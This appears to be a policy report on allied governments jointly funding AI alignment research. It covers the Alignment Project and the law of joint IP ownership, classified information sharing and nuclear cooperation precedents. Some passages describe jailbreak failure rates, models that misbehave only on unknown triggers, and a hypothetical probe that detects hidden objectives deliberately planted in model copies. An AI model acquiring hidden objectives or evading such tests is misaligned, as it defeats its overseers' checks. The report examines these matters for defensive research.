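# Jointly funded alignment research between allied governments: ownership, secrecy, publication and export control

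## Joint government funding of alignment research today

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. AI companies do this research on their own models. Since 2025 governments have also begun to fund it jointly. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia all back a fund called the Alignment Project, alongside companies and charities. Each government keeps its own rules on who owns research results, what stays secret, what researchers may publish and what may leave the country. Legislators mostly wrote those rules for other purposes, and the rules work poorly together when allies jointly fund work on a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies own most of these models.

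The case for public funding is that current safety methods fall short. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and leads the fund, considers today's ways of training and controlling AI "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". In late November 2026, it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Applicants to the fund choose between two problems, described in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how to build one that does not attempt them.

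### What an alignment project needs and yields

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta holds one of the fund's Canadian grants, for work on measuring language model failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and subtle safety violations (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the real rate. Even at the real rate, a product that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred harmful ones.

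Jiang proposes using standard statistical tools for rare events, which language model evaluators have so far used little. The textbook example is importance sampling, in which the tester sends the model far more of the prompts that tend to cause failures, then reduces the weight of those failures to match ordinary use. If a class of prompts is a thousand times as common in the test as in ordinary use, each failure in that class counts as one thousandth of a failure. With a good choice of prompts, the estimate becomes usable after far fewer runs. However, the tester has to know roughly which prompts cause failures, so a model that misbehaves only on a trigger nobody has thought of will still pass.

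A study of this kind needs researchers, computing power, access to a capable model and a set of test prompts. The fund can cover salaries and does not restrict applicants' nationality (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch (Davidson, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, 2025). UK AISI will also consider dedicated hardware where security or safety requires it.

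Access to the model is harder to buy. The fund can offer credits for prompting a company's model over a network and reading its replies, which may be enough for counting failures. These credits do not give researchers the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that allow whoever holds them to run and alter the model. A team that wants to look inside a privately held model therefore needs the owner's help. Even UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to compel them to share models, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days.

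Test sets lose much of their value once they are public, because a developer may train a model on them, knowingly or not, and a good score then means little. Some also contain dangerous material. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but "selective disclosure" of data on weapons and cyberattacks and of insights into jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute summarises the argument in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

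The fund accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as finished work. Testing a real model also tends to produce a list of its weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. A list that helps a developer repair a model can also help an attacker misuse it.

### The national institutes and their network

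The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it was set up in November 2023 and is a directorate of the UK science department. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian CAISI) places part of its research with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that runs the programme independently. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also abbreviated to CAISI, so this report calls the two bodies Canadian CAISI and US CAISI.

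These bodies meet in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began work in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It built on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit that May. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

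The new name fairly describes the members' work, which is comparing ways of testing. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to good practice. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results from different evaluators comparable and get the best performance from a model. This is useful groundwork for joint research, since two governments that measure differently may disagree about whether a project has succeeded. But the members cooperate only on methods, whereas the Alignment Project has a shared research budget.

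### The Alignment Project

The fund opened for applications on July 30, 2025, according to the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. It started with a little over £15 million, and the UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, computing or venture capital. The first coalition included Canadian CAISI and CIFAR, as well as two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects. The other members were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

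In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and three other funders joined, and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Governments therefore provide only part of the money, and several of the other funders sell the kind of system under study. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, defended the arrangement by arguing that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. That is a good reason for a company to fund outside researchers, but it doesn't settle how much influence the company should have over which of them get the money.

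UK AISI ran the competition in two stages. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which UK AISI staff called research sponsors judged for quality. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a sponsor, typically for three weeks, on the plan, methods and budget. To avoid "advocacy bias", UK AISI kept the sponsor off the panel that assessed the full proposal. A selection board made the final decision. Proposals had to pass on all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team. Certain funders could also apply their own scoring, so the coalition did not judge proposals entirely jointly.

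The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and the fund made 60 awards to projects in 8 countries. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with about 59% of those shortlisted. UK AISI therefore rejected most applications at the short-form stage, where the timetable allowed about a week between the deadline and the first results.

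The winners are taking quite different approaches. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the exchange. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

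The fund normally awards grants of £50,000 to £1 million and pays them monthly in arrears against milestones. Canadian CAISI offered up to C$1 million through CIFAR, for Canadian research only. Four projects, including Jiang's, each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a second year possible. The first year takes C$660,000, and the remaining C$340,000 would fund a second year for about two of the projects. The fund otherwise accepts applicants from anywhere, so reserving Canadian money for Canadian researchers is close to what science funders call a virtual pot.

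It is unclear how much of the £27 million the fund has awarded. In February 2026, UK AISI described the sum as "available", as did the UK government in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also announced a second round for that summer. By August, UK AISI was stating in *The Alignment Project* that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The average grant would then be about £450,000, which is well within the permitted range and so doesn't settle whether the full sum was awarded. UK AISI may have put the remaining money into first-round projects after the second round did not go ahead, or someone may have reported the size of the fund as the sum awarded. It is safer to say that the coalition made over £27 million available.

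In March 2026, UK AISI expected to reopen applications for a second round that summer, but it did not do so. By August it had posted a notice on its site that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. No new call for alignment research appears to have followed by early December.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI's technical staff are its most critical asset and that it should not overstretch them by, for instance, "becoming a research funder". The word "becoming" is odd, because UK AISI had launched two grant schemes even before the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a programme on risks to society's systems, which selected 20 projects, and the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security and safety. The worry is still reasonable,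 because giving each of 101 shortlisted proposals a sponsor for about three weeks takes a good deal of time from people who could be testing models. But that help is part of what the fund offers, and a funder without such staff would have trouble telling a promising alignment proposal from a fashionable one. The objection seems stronger against UK AISI running the competition alone than against governments paying for the research.

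### The UK–Canada partnership of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI safety science that they first announced in May 2024. *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out three areas of work. The two governments will collaborate on compatible security standards. They will share more information, sending sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

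The governments promise to establish the technical exchanges, but only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement includes no research money. It also has no rules on who would own joint results or who could publish them, which is unsurprising because there is no joint project. The partnership could give a future project a channel for sharing sensitive information and, if the staff exchanges happen, people who have worked at both institutes.

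### Four limits and an example project

Any larger programme between allies will face limits from ownership, secrecy, publication and export control. The governments that pay, the institutions that do the work and the company whose model they study may all claim the results. The Alignment Project leaves ownership with the grantee and takes a licence. A government that holds classified information decides for itself which allies may see it. Researchers want to publish their findings, but a funder may want some of them withheld, and the Alignment Project handles this conflict case by case. A government can also restrict exports of software and technical knowledge, even to allies, and in June 2026 the United States used that power against Anthropic's two most advanced models.

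As a hypothetical example of how these limits work together, three allied governments, A, B and C, put 100 million into a tool that detects hidden objectives in a frontier model. A hidden objective is an unintended goal that a model has picked up in training and that ordinary tests do not reveal.

| Government | Pays | What comes from that country |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | The frontier model, which a private company owns |
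| B | 30 million | A classified test set |
| C | 10 million | Researchers of several nationalities |

The company in A might train a known objective into some copies of its model, such as favoring one supplier in purchasing advice, and leave other copies clean. The researchers from C would give both kinds of copy the same prompts and record the activity inside each. They would use the recordings to build a detector that scores how likely a model is to have a hidden objective, then try it on the company's real model using B's test set. B's intelligence service wrote the prompts in that set around attacks it has reason to fear, so anyone who reads them learns something about what B knows.

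The project yields a detection tool, a scientific paper and a list of weaknesses in the company's model. The tool is based on measurements of a private product and on tests with secret prompts. The paper needs enough detail for other scientists to check the result, and some of that detail may reveal what B's prompts were about. The company needs the list to repair the model, and B wants it to learn whether its own ministries are exposed. Until the repairs are finished, anyone else who obtains the list can learn from it how to misuse the model.

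## Who owns findings, software and data

A government that pays for research does not automatically own the results. If governments A, B and C put 100 million into the detection tool without agreeing on ownership, the researchers who build it, or their employers, will normally own it. The three governments may then need permission to run it. Funders avoid this by agreeing in advance on who owns each result and who may use it.

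### Ownership, user rights and secrecy

The owner of an invention or a program can use it, sell it and stop other people from using it. Someone with user rights can use it only for stated purposes, normally under a licence. The owner can license others as well only if that licence is non-exclusive.

Agreements for joint research also separate background information, which a party owned before the project or made outside it, from foreground information, which the project produces. In the example, the company's weights and B's test set are background, and the detector looks like foreground.

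The law protects this material in several ways. A patent covers an invention for up to 20 years in the country that grants it, and in return the applicant must publish how the invention works. Copyright covers the text of a program as soon as someone writes it, but not the method behind the program. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. The company treats its weights as a trade secret, while B protects its prompts as classified information under national security law.

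A government-purpose licence lets a government use software for its own work, and give it to contractors for that work, while the developer keeps exclusive commercial rights. US defence contracts normally include this licence for software that the government and the contractor have both paid to develop. The developer's exclusive rights last five years unless the two sides agree on another period. Five years is a long time for a detector built for a particular model if AI developers replace that model after a year or so.

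Allies can benefit from such a licence. In a 1995 rulemaking notice, the Defense Department refused to limit "government purposes" to US government contracts, reasoning that a narrower definition would ignore foreign governments' contributions to development under cooperative agreements. But the licence belongs to the United States, so an ally gets the software only if the US government shares it.

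### Four ways to allocate ownership

Under the simplest rule, the employer of whoever produced a result owns it. British law does this for most inventions that researchers make in their normal duties, and American employers usually get the same result through employment contracts. In the example, a university in C would own the detector code and the company would own anything its engineers added. No one has to transfer ownership, but a working tool may need both parts, and either owner could block its use. The team from C may also have to work in the company's offices to record the model's activity, and the visitor agreement they sign there could assign their inventions to the company.

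A funder can instead name the grant recipient as owner and take a licence for itself, as the Alignment Project does. The recipient is often the university that would own the results under the employer rule anyway, but the licence lets the funder use them without relying on the university's goodwill.

The participants can also create a joint body to own the results. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, works partly in this way. With a single owner, an outside company needs only one signature to license a result, and no member can license it alone. The joint body must be able to hold property and sign contracts, which ITER can do by treaty. A, B and C would have to set up something similar, which is a lot of work for one tool.

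Joint ownership needs no new body and looks fair to governments that have all paid. However, Business Queensland's *Your rights as a joint owner of intellectual property*, an Australian state government's guide for firms, warns that parties sometimes agree to own something jointly without agreeing on the terms. They also need to settle whether each owner may use or license the property without the others' consent, and whether an owner who does so owes the others royalties. Otherwise the default rules of national law apply, and these differ between allies.

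### Joint ownership in American, British and French law

The drug companies Schering and Roussel jointly owned a US patent on a treatment for prostate cancer. In 1995 Schering sued a rival, Zeneca, for infringing it, and within weeks Roussel gave Zeneca a licence. Schering objected that the owners had agreed either could sue infringers, and that this right would be worth little if the other could license the defendant. The Federal Circuit, the main US appeals court for patents, upheld the licence in *Schering Corporation v. Roussel-UCLAF SA* (1997). The two companies had agreed detailed terms for lawsuits but had not restricted licensing, so Roussel could license whomever it liked. Schering kept only the right to claim damages for any earlier infringement.

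Under the US patent statute (govinfo, *Title 35—Patents*), each joint owner may make, use and sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the profits. The statute does not mention licensing, but court decisions allow each owner to license the invention without the others' consent.

British law treats an owner's own use of a jointly owned patent the same way, but has the opposite rule on licensing. According to the UK government's commentary on the Patents Act, *Section 36*, one owner cannot license the patent unless all the others consent. An official called the comptroller can order a licence if the owners reach deadlock, but in both disputes the commentary describes, officials found no deadlock and ordered nothing.

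France has a third rule, translated in French Business Law's *Article L613-29 of the French Intellectual Property Code*. A co-owner may grant a non-exclusive licence, but must first send the other owners the draft licence and offer to sell them its share at a stated price. They have three months to block the licence by buying that share.

| If the contract is silent | United States | United Kingdom | France |
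|---|---|---|---|
| Can one owner use the invention itself? | Yes, and it keeps the profits | Yes, and it keeps the profits | Yes, but it owes fair compensation to owners who neither use nor license the invention |
| Can one owner license an outsider? | Yes | Only with every owner's consent | Yes, non-exclusively, with notice and compensation, unless another owner buys its share |

Suppose A, B and C jointly own patents on the detector in the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and a security firm asks A for a licence. Each country's default rule normally governs its own patent, so A can license the US patent without B and C, needs their consent for the UK patent, and has to wait up to three months for the French one.

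Under British law, joint owners hold equal shares unless they agree otherwise, whatever each contributed, so A's 60 million would buy the same third as C's 10 million. A joint owner may act through agents, but if B hired an outside contractor to run the detector, a court would ask whether this was in substance B's own use or a licence, which would need the consent of A and C.

The United States is unusual in letting a joint owner license a patent alone without sharing the income. *Rights of Co-Owners to License Patent Rights*, a 2014 comparison by the law firm Ladas & Parry, found few if any other countries that do. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea all require the other owners' consent. The three governments behind the Alignment Project therefore start with much the same rule, and a contract that doesn't address licensing becomes riskier when an American partner joins.

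US and British law differ more on code than on patents. A joint owner of a US copyright can use or license the work without the other owners' consent but must share the profits with them, as the court explained in *Oddo v. Ries* (OpenJurist). Under British law, anything that needs the copyright owner's permission needs the permission of all the joint owners, which on its face includes copying by one of them. A British agency could be free to use a jointly patented method but still need its partners' consent to copy the program that carries it out.

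### The Alignment Project's licence

The AI Security Institute told applicants that the recipient owns any intellectual property it develops with the funding. The Alignment Project receives a "non-exclusive, irrecoverable and royalty-free, sub-licensable, worldwide license" to use it. "Irrecoverable" is almost certainly a slip for "irrevocable", which means the recipient cannot withdraw the licence. The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, uses "irrevocable" in a nearly identical list in its own grant terms, *Intellectual property (IP)*.

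This arrangement is good for both sides, because a university can build a company on its results, and the funders can use them anywhere without paying and let others do the same. But the Australian terms are clearer about what the funder may do. They include the right to adapt the material and use it for any purpose, whereas the Alignment Project's clause contains only the word "use". The difference matters for alignment software because someone will have to modify a detector for each new model.

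The host institution signs its funding agreement with "the funder(s)", which also leaves unclear who holds the licence. If every coalition member holds it, Anthropic, a member, can use a detector that a university built to study a competitor's model. If only the British government holds it, Canada and Australia need a sub-licence from Britain. The funding agreement should name the licensees and specify whether they may pass the software to companies.

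The licence covers only what the recipient develops with the fund's money. It does not cover a program the recipient wrote earlier or a company's model, so the funders could hold full rights to a detector but have no right to use the program or model it needs to run.

### ITER's rules on intellectual property

ITER's members are the European Atomic Energy Community, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They supply components as well as money, so they needed rules for technology that their companies had developed before the project. The founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), sets out these rules in an annex.

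In the ITER fusion project, a member, or the contractor it hires, owns what it creates for the project. It must give the other members and the ITER Organization an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer the other members a licence on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. The members only encourage one another to license their results for uses outside fusion. The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent and licenses it to members in much the same way.

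The members reserved joint ownership for cases where nobody can separate the contributions, and the creators must then agree on terms among themselves. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that handles Europe's share of ITER, has a similar requirement in a model contract. If it and a contractor choose to own new results jointly, they must sign a separate co-ownership agreement.

Background intellectual property stays with its owner. But if a member builds it into a component, and ITER needs it to build, run or repair the machine, the other members get a free licence to use it for research, unless it is a trade secret. The ITER Organization can use a trade secret without charge to build, operate, maintain and repair the facilities. The owner promises the other members only that it will use its "best efforts" to license the secret, or supply the component, for payment.

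All these licences continue after a member withdraws and after the treaty ends. A similar rule in the example project would let B and C keep using the detector if A left, although A could still refuse to export new versions.

ITER's annex covers more material than the Alignment Project's clause, but for fewer purposes. It has rules on background intellectual property, which the Alignment Project lacks, and its free licences are for fusion research only. The ITER Organization's *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* notes that access and obligations can vary a great deal between categories of intellectual property. How a result is classified therefore matters a great deal, and the detection tool's classification is open to argument.

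### Who may use the detection tool

Suppose the detector is a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds. For each prompt, the researchers record the activity in one layer of the model as a list of numbers, h. Training produces a second list of the same length, w, and a constant, b. The detector multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w, adds up the products and adds b:

score = w · h + b

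The researchers choose w and b so that the score is high for copies of the model with the planted objective and low for clean copies. If the layer has 10,000 numbers, the fitted detector consists of 10,001 numbers and a few lines of code.

These numbers are foreground, because the project produced them. The company could reply that they derive from its weights and are useless without them. ITER's members defined "improvements" to existing intellectual property, including derivative works, but set no separate ownership rule for them. Under their annex, the detector would probably belong to whoever made it. A company that lends a frontier model is likely to ask for better terms, so the parties should agree on ownership before it lends the model.

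The detector reveals a little background. Anyone who holds it learns the size of the layer and which pattern of activity goes with the planted objective, but cannot rebuild the model from that. The recordings are more sensitive, because an engineer with enough examples of a layer's inputs and outputs could train an imitation of it. They are formally foreground, since the project made them, but the company has good reason to treat them like its weights. B has a similar reason to protect the recordings from the final test, which may reveal something about its prompts.

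| Item | Status | What it reveals about the company's model | Use on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Background | Everything | None |
| Recordings of activity | Foreground made from background | Possibly a great deal | Very little |
| Fitted detector | Foreground | The layer's size and one pattern of activity | Will not normally work |
| Training code and method | Foreground | Nothing, if the team removes details of the model | Yes, with access to that model |

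If B wants to run the tool on another company's model, the fitted detector will not normally work. The other model's layer may have a different length, and even at the same length its numbers stand for different things. B has to train a new detector, which means planting an objective in copies of the second model and recording their activity. This requires the training code, the method, the prompts and the second company's cooperation. A licence to "the detection tool" that covered only the fitted detector would be almost useless to B, so B should ask for the training code by name.

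The licence B needs also depends on how it plans to use the tool. A licence modelled on ITER's would let B adapt the tool for publicly funded research. Checking a product before a ministry buys it is government business and may not count as research, so B would want a government-purpose licence for that. The company in A may object that a competitor is benefiting from its secrets. This objection is reasonable if the code contains details of the company's model, but much weaker if the researchers have removed them.

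### Should governments own what they pay for?

The argument for public ownership has three premises: taxpayers fund the research; whoever funds research should control the result, since otherwise the public may have to pay again to use it; and a government can control a result only by owning it.

Taxpayers pay only part of the cost of the Alignment Project, and in the example the company lends a model that may have cost many times the project's budget. But lending the model does not use it up, and the company gets a valuable list of the model's weaknesses in return. These points support a public share in the results more than full public ownership.

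A free licence resolves a funder's reasonable concern about paying twice. If the funder takes more control than that, the tool may go unmaintained, because a university has less reason to maintain a tool it doesn't own and a ministry often has nobody to do so. A funder that mainly wants its money back can take repayments from sales, as the BIRD Foundation does for joint American and Israeli projects. Still, the usual argument for private ownership, that owners invest in products, seems weaker here than in medicine, because fewer customers will pay for a detector than for a drug.

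The third premise is the weakest. The law firm Foot Anstey points out in *Five potential issues with co-ownership of IPRs* that a licence can give a party rights at least equal to a joint owner's, usually with greater clarity. But a non-exclusive licence does not let the funder stop the owner from doing something harmful. A large developer could buy the university's spin-off company and keep the detector from its rivals, or the owner could sell the list of weaknesses. A rule like ITER's, under which the owner must offer the other members equal terms, would limit the first danger, and a duty of confidentiality would limit the second.

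Public ownership also leaves open which government should own the tool when three have paid for it. If all three own it, they need a contract to avoid the default rules on joint ownership. If one owns it for the group, the other two are licensees anyway. Public ownership makes more sense when one government pays for everything and no company lends a model. For allied alignment research, a broad licence with limits on what the owner may do looks better.

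### Patents, methods and code

For the most part, user rights should matter more than patents to funders of alignment research, because the researchers mostly produce methods and code. British and other European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". Anyone may use a method from a published paper unless someone holds a patent on it. A patent can take years to obtain, and by then the model under study may be obsolete. ITER's members, who build magnets and vacuum vessels, have far more to patent.

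Inventors can still obtain patents on software with a technical effect, and a partner that holds one could block the others from using a method they helped develop. The partners can easily prevent this by promising not to enforce such patents against one another.

Copyright in code arises automatically, and only the owner can license it. The Alignment Project lets host institutions bring in individual consultants and leaves the hosts to arrange the contracts. In Britain, a freelance programmer normally keeps the copyright unless they sign it away. Without that signature, a host university cannot give the funders a valid licence to the consultant's code.

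For work on frontier models, trade secrets matter more than patents or copyright. ITER's members gave one another firm rights to new results and much weaker rights to confidential background. That was workable for a machine they were building together, because the ITER Organization could use the secrets it needed to run the machine. In an alignment project, the confidential background is the model. Even if the governments own all of the detector's code, they can't test it unless the company gives them access to the model, on terms the company largely sets.

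## Classified information and what allies may share

The company in A can decide who sees its model, but B's test set is classified by B's government. A researcher who passes one of the test prompts to someone not authorized to see it may be committing a crime, and neither the project's managers nor the other two governments can give that authorization. The restriction can also cover whatever the researchers write about the prompts.

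### How information becomes classified

Allies' systems differ in detail, but the American one shows how they generally work. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage does not rise to serious, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

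These rules do not normally apply when a company uses its own money to find a flaw in its own model. They are more likely to apply to work that the government pays for. A grant holder who believes a result needs classifying must protect it accordingly and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. During that time, the researcher could not safely discuss the result with foreign colleagues.

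The order also gives research some protection. Officials may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security, and they may not classify anything to hide errors or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, although a researcher cannot enforce that rule in court. Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification within the agency and then appeal to a panel drawn from several departments.

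Normally only the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority from the same agency can downgrade it. Officials choose a date or event that will end the secrecy. If they cannot settle on an earlier date, the information stays classified for 10 years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive. A leak does not end the secrecy, so if B has a similar rule, cleared researchers would still have to treat its prompts as secret even if they appeared on the internet.

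Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information must mark the new document with the same classification as the source. They do not need the authority to classify information themselves. A slide that paraphrases three of B's prompts therefore has the same classification as the prompts. A document with several classified sources stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them.

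Facts that are harmless individually can also become classified in combination if together they reveal something damaging. Suppose one page names the model that a ministry uses, another lists the kinds of document the ministry feeds it, and a third gives the model's failure rate on each kind. Someone with all three pages could forge the kind of document that the model is most likely to get wrong.

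### Releasability and the third-country rule

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a need to know. If the person is a foreigner, the originating government must also have approved the information's release to their country. American officials mark this decision on the document. For example, "REL TO USA, GBR" means that the United States has released it only to Britain. B could release its prompts to A and refuse them to C, even though C is a partner in the project.

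Governments have long attached such conditions. In a 1956 NATO agreement on atomic information, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1956), the United States kept the right to decide how widely its information could be shared and what kinds of people could see it.

A government that receives classified information from an ally may not pass it to a third country without the ally's consent, so A could not give B's prompts to C unless B agreed. Under the American order, officials must also protect an ally's information at least as well as the ally does, and must presume that its unauthorised disclosure would damage US national security. If A followed these rules, it could not decide on its own that B's prompts were harmless.

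Two governments that expect to exchange secrets regularly usually sign a general security agreement. It matches their classification levels, limits the use of shared information to the purpose it was given for, and forbids passing it on. It does not oblige either side to share anything. With an agreement in place, the partners in a research project don't have to negotiate basic protection from the beginning.

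A, B and C would need either an agreement between each pair or one that all three sign. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have a three-way agreement on naval nuclear propulsion (UK Government, 2024), in which they promise "full security protection" for the classified information they exchange.

### Sensitive and commercially confidential material

Much of what an alignment project needs to protect is not classified at all.

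| Kind of information | Who restricts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | A government official with legal authority | B's test set |
| Sensitive but unclassified | A government body, under its handling rules | A's notes on which ministries plan to buy the model |
| Commercially confidential | The company, mainly through contracts and trade secret law | The model's weights |

Allies differ on what counts as classified. In Britain, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a handling marking for material below SECRET. But the FCDO's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), which updates the US–UK nuclear treaty of 1958, defines British information as classified from OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE upwards and American information from Confidential upwards. It leaves the American handling of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material to a separate instrument. An alignment agreement would need a similar definition. Without one, Washington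 might protect a British test report more strictly than London does, or not at all.

Commercial confidentiality has a practical advantage for research because a company can let a foreign scientist see its model within days under a non-disclosure agreement. The company does not have to ask whether the information is releasable to that scientist's country, although export controls may still apply.

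### The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but a 1946 American law then stopped the two countries from sharing nuclear information. They worked separately, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. The 1958 agreement restored the exchange. It allows the two countries to share classified information, materials and equipment for atomic weapons, for submarine and other naval reactors, and for reducing nuclear threats. It does not allow them to transfer the weapons themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country.

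Neither side has to share everything. The originator shares weapon design information when, after consulting the other side, it judges that the recipient needs the information to improve its own weapons. The originator's internal approval process still applies. The recipient cannot give the information to a third country unless the originator authorises this or confirms that it has already shared the same information with that country. Both governments review any work derived from the exchange before publication.

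Scientists do much of the work in joint working groups, each on a technical subject such as warhead physics, non-nuclear materials or computing. Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*, a record of a ministerial answer to the British Parliament, lists 16 groups in 2002. From 1998 to 2001 the groups held 790 meetings, 283 in Britain and 507 in the United States. With 16 groups, that is about one meeting per group each month. In October 2000, scientists from all three American weapons laboratories attended a meeting on warhead physics at Aldermaston, the site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

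In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), British officials told the House of Lords that one benefit of the agreement is a second scientific community that can challenge the first, which is very valuable because few people are qualified to work on these problems. They also said that the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money, but they could not give a figure. More material flows into Britain than out of it.

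This evidence comes from people who run the programme, and the most important results are secret. The agreement has lasted more than 65 years and been amended ten times, which is better evidence that both governments find it useful but does not show how much it has improved their research. Outside scrutiny has also weakened, because the 2024 amendment removed the expiry date on transfers of materials and equipment, which had brought the agreement back to Parliament every ten years. An official called some of the changes "housekeeping" but withdrew the word after members objected.

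The working groups would suit alignment research well. Evaluators in A and B could meet monthly to criticise each other's methods without either government handing over its full test set. C might find it harder to join because it brings only researchers and a small share of the money, so it has less to exchange. Britain, by contrast, got the 1958 agreement shortly after testing a thermonuclear weapon, and its officials still say the whole relationship depends on Britain being an independent nuclear power.

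### Teutates

France and Britain share a laboratory but keep their results from each other. Both need to check that their nuclear warheads still work without nuclear tests, so they use conventional explosives to compress the materials inside a sealed vessel and take X-ray images during the compression.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2012) sets out Teutates, an arrangement Britain and France signed in 2010. They agreed to build one experimental facility, EPURE, at Valduc in France, and a centre at Aldermaston to develop EPURE's X-ray technology. France paid for the first phase of EPURE and Britain for the Aldermaston centre. From 2015 they split the joint costs equally, and each pays for its own national work. The treaty is meant to last for the 50-year life of the facilities.

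Each country prepares its experiments in its own area of EPURE, with its own staff, and runs them without scrutiny from the other country, provided the experiments meet the safety rules. *10 Years of Cooperation between France and the UK*, an account by the French atomic energy commission (CEA) and the British defence ministry, confirms that the partners share neither the experimental set-ups nor the results. Mixed teams operate the X-ray machine and the control room. Even the French facility manager, who is legally responsible for the site, needs British agreement to inspect the British area and must go with the senior British manager.

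The two sides signed a general security agreement in 2008, before they designed the laboratory, and it governs any classified information they do exchange.

EPURE's first French experiment took place in October 2014, and the French teams had carried out more than ten by the programme's tenth anniversary. The British buildings opened in 2019. The treaty called for a second X-ray machine by 2019 and a third by 2022, but EPURE did not start operating with two until 2023, according to *Performances of a dual-axis radiographic diagnostic for hydrotest* (2025). Both are the same general type as the original French machine. The joint teams built Merlin at Aldermaston to be the second machine, but it is a different type, so it was apparently not yet part of the system.

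The CEA states that sharing the facility has significantly reduced costs, but gives no figure. The Arms Control Association's *UK, France Sign Nuclear Collaboration Treaty* reported that the British government had no estimate of the savings when the treaty was signed. Outsiders can see that the partners built a working laboratory, a few years late, and kept their data separate, but they cannot judge the quality of the experiments.

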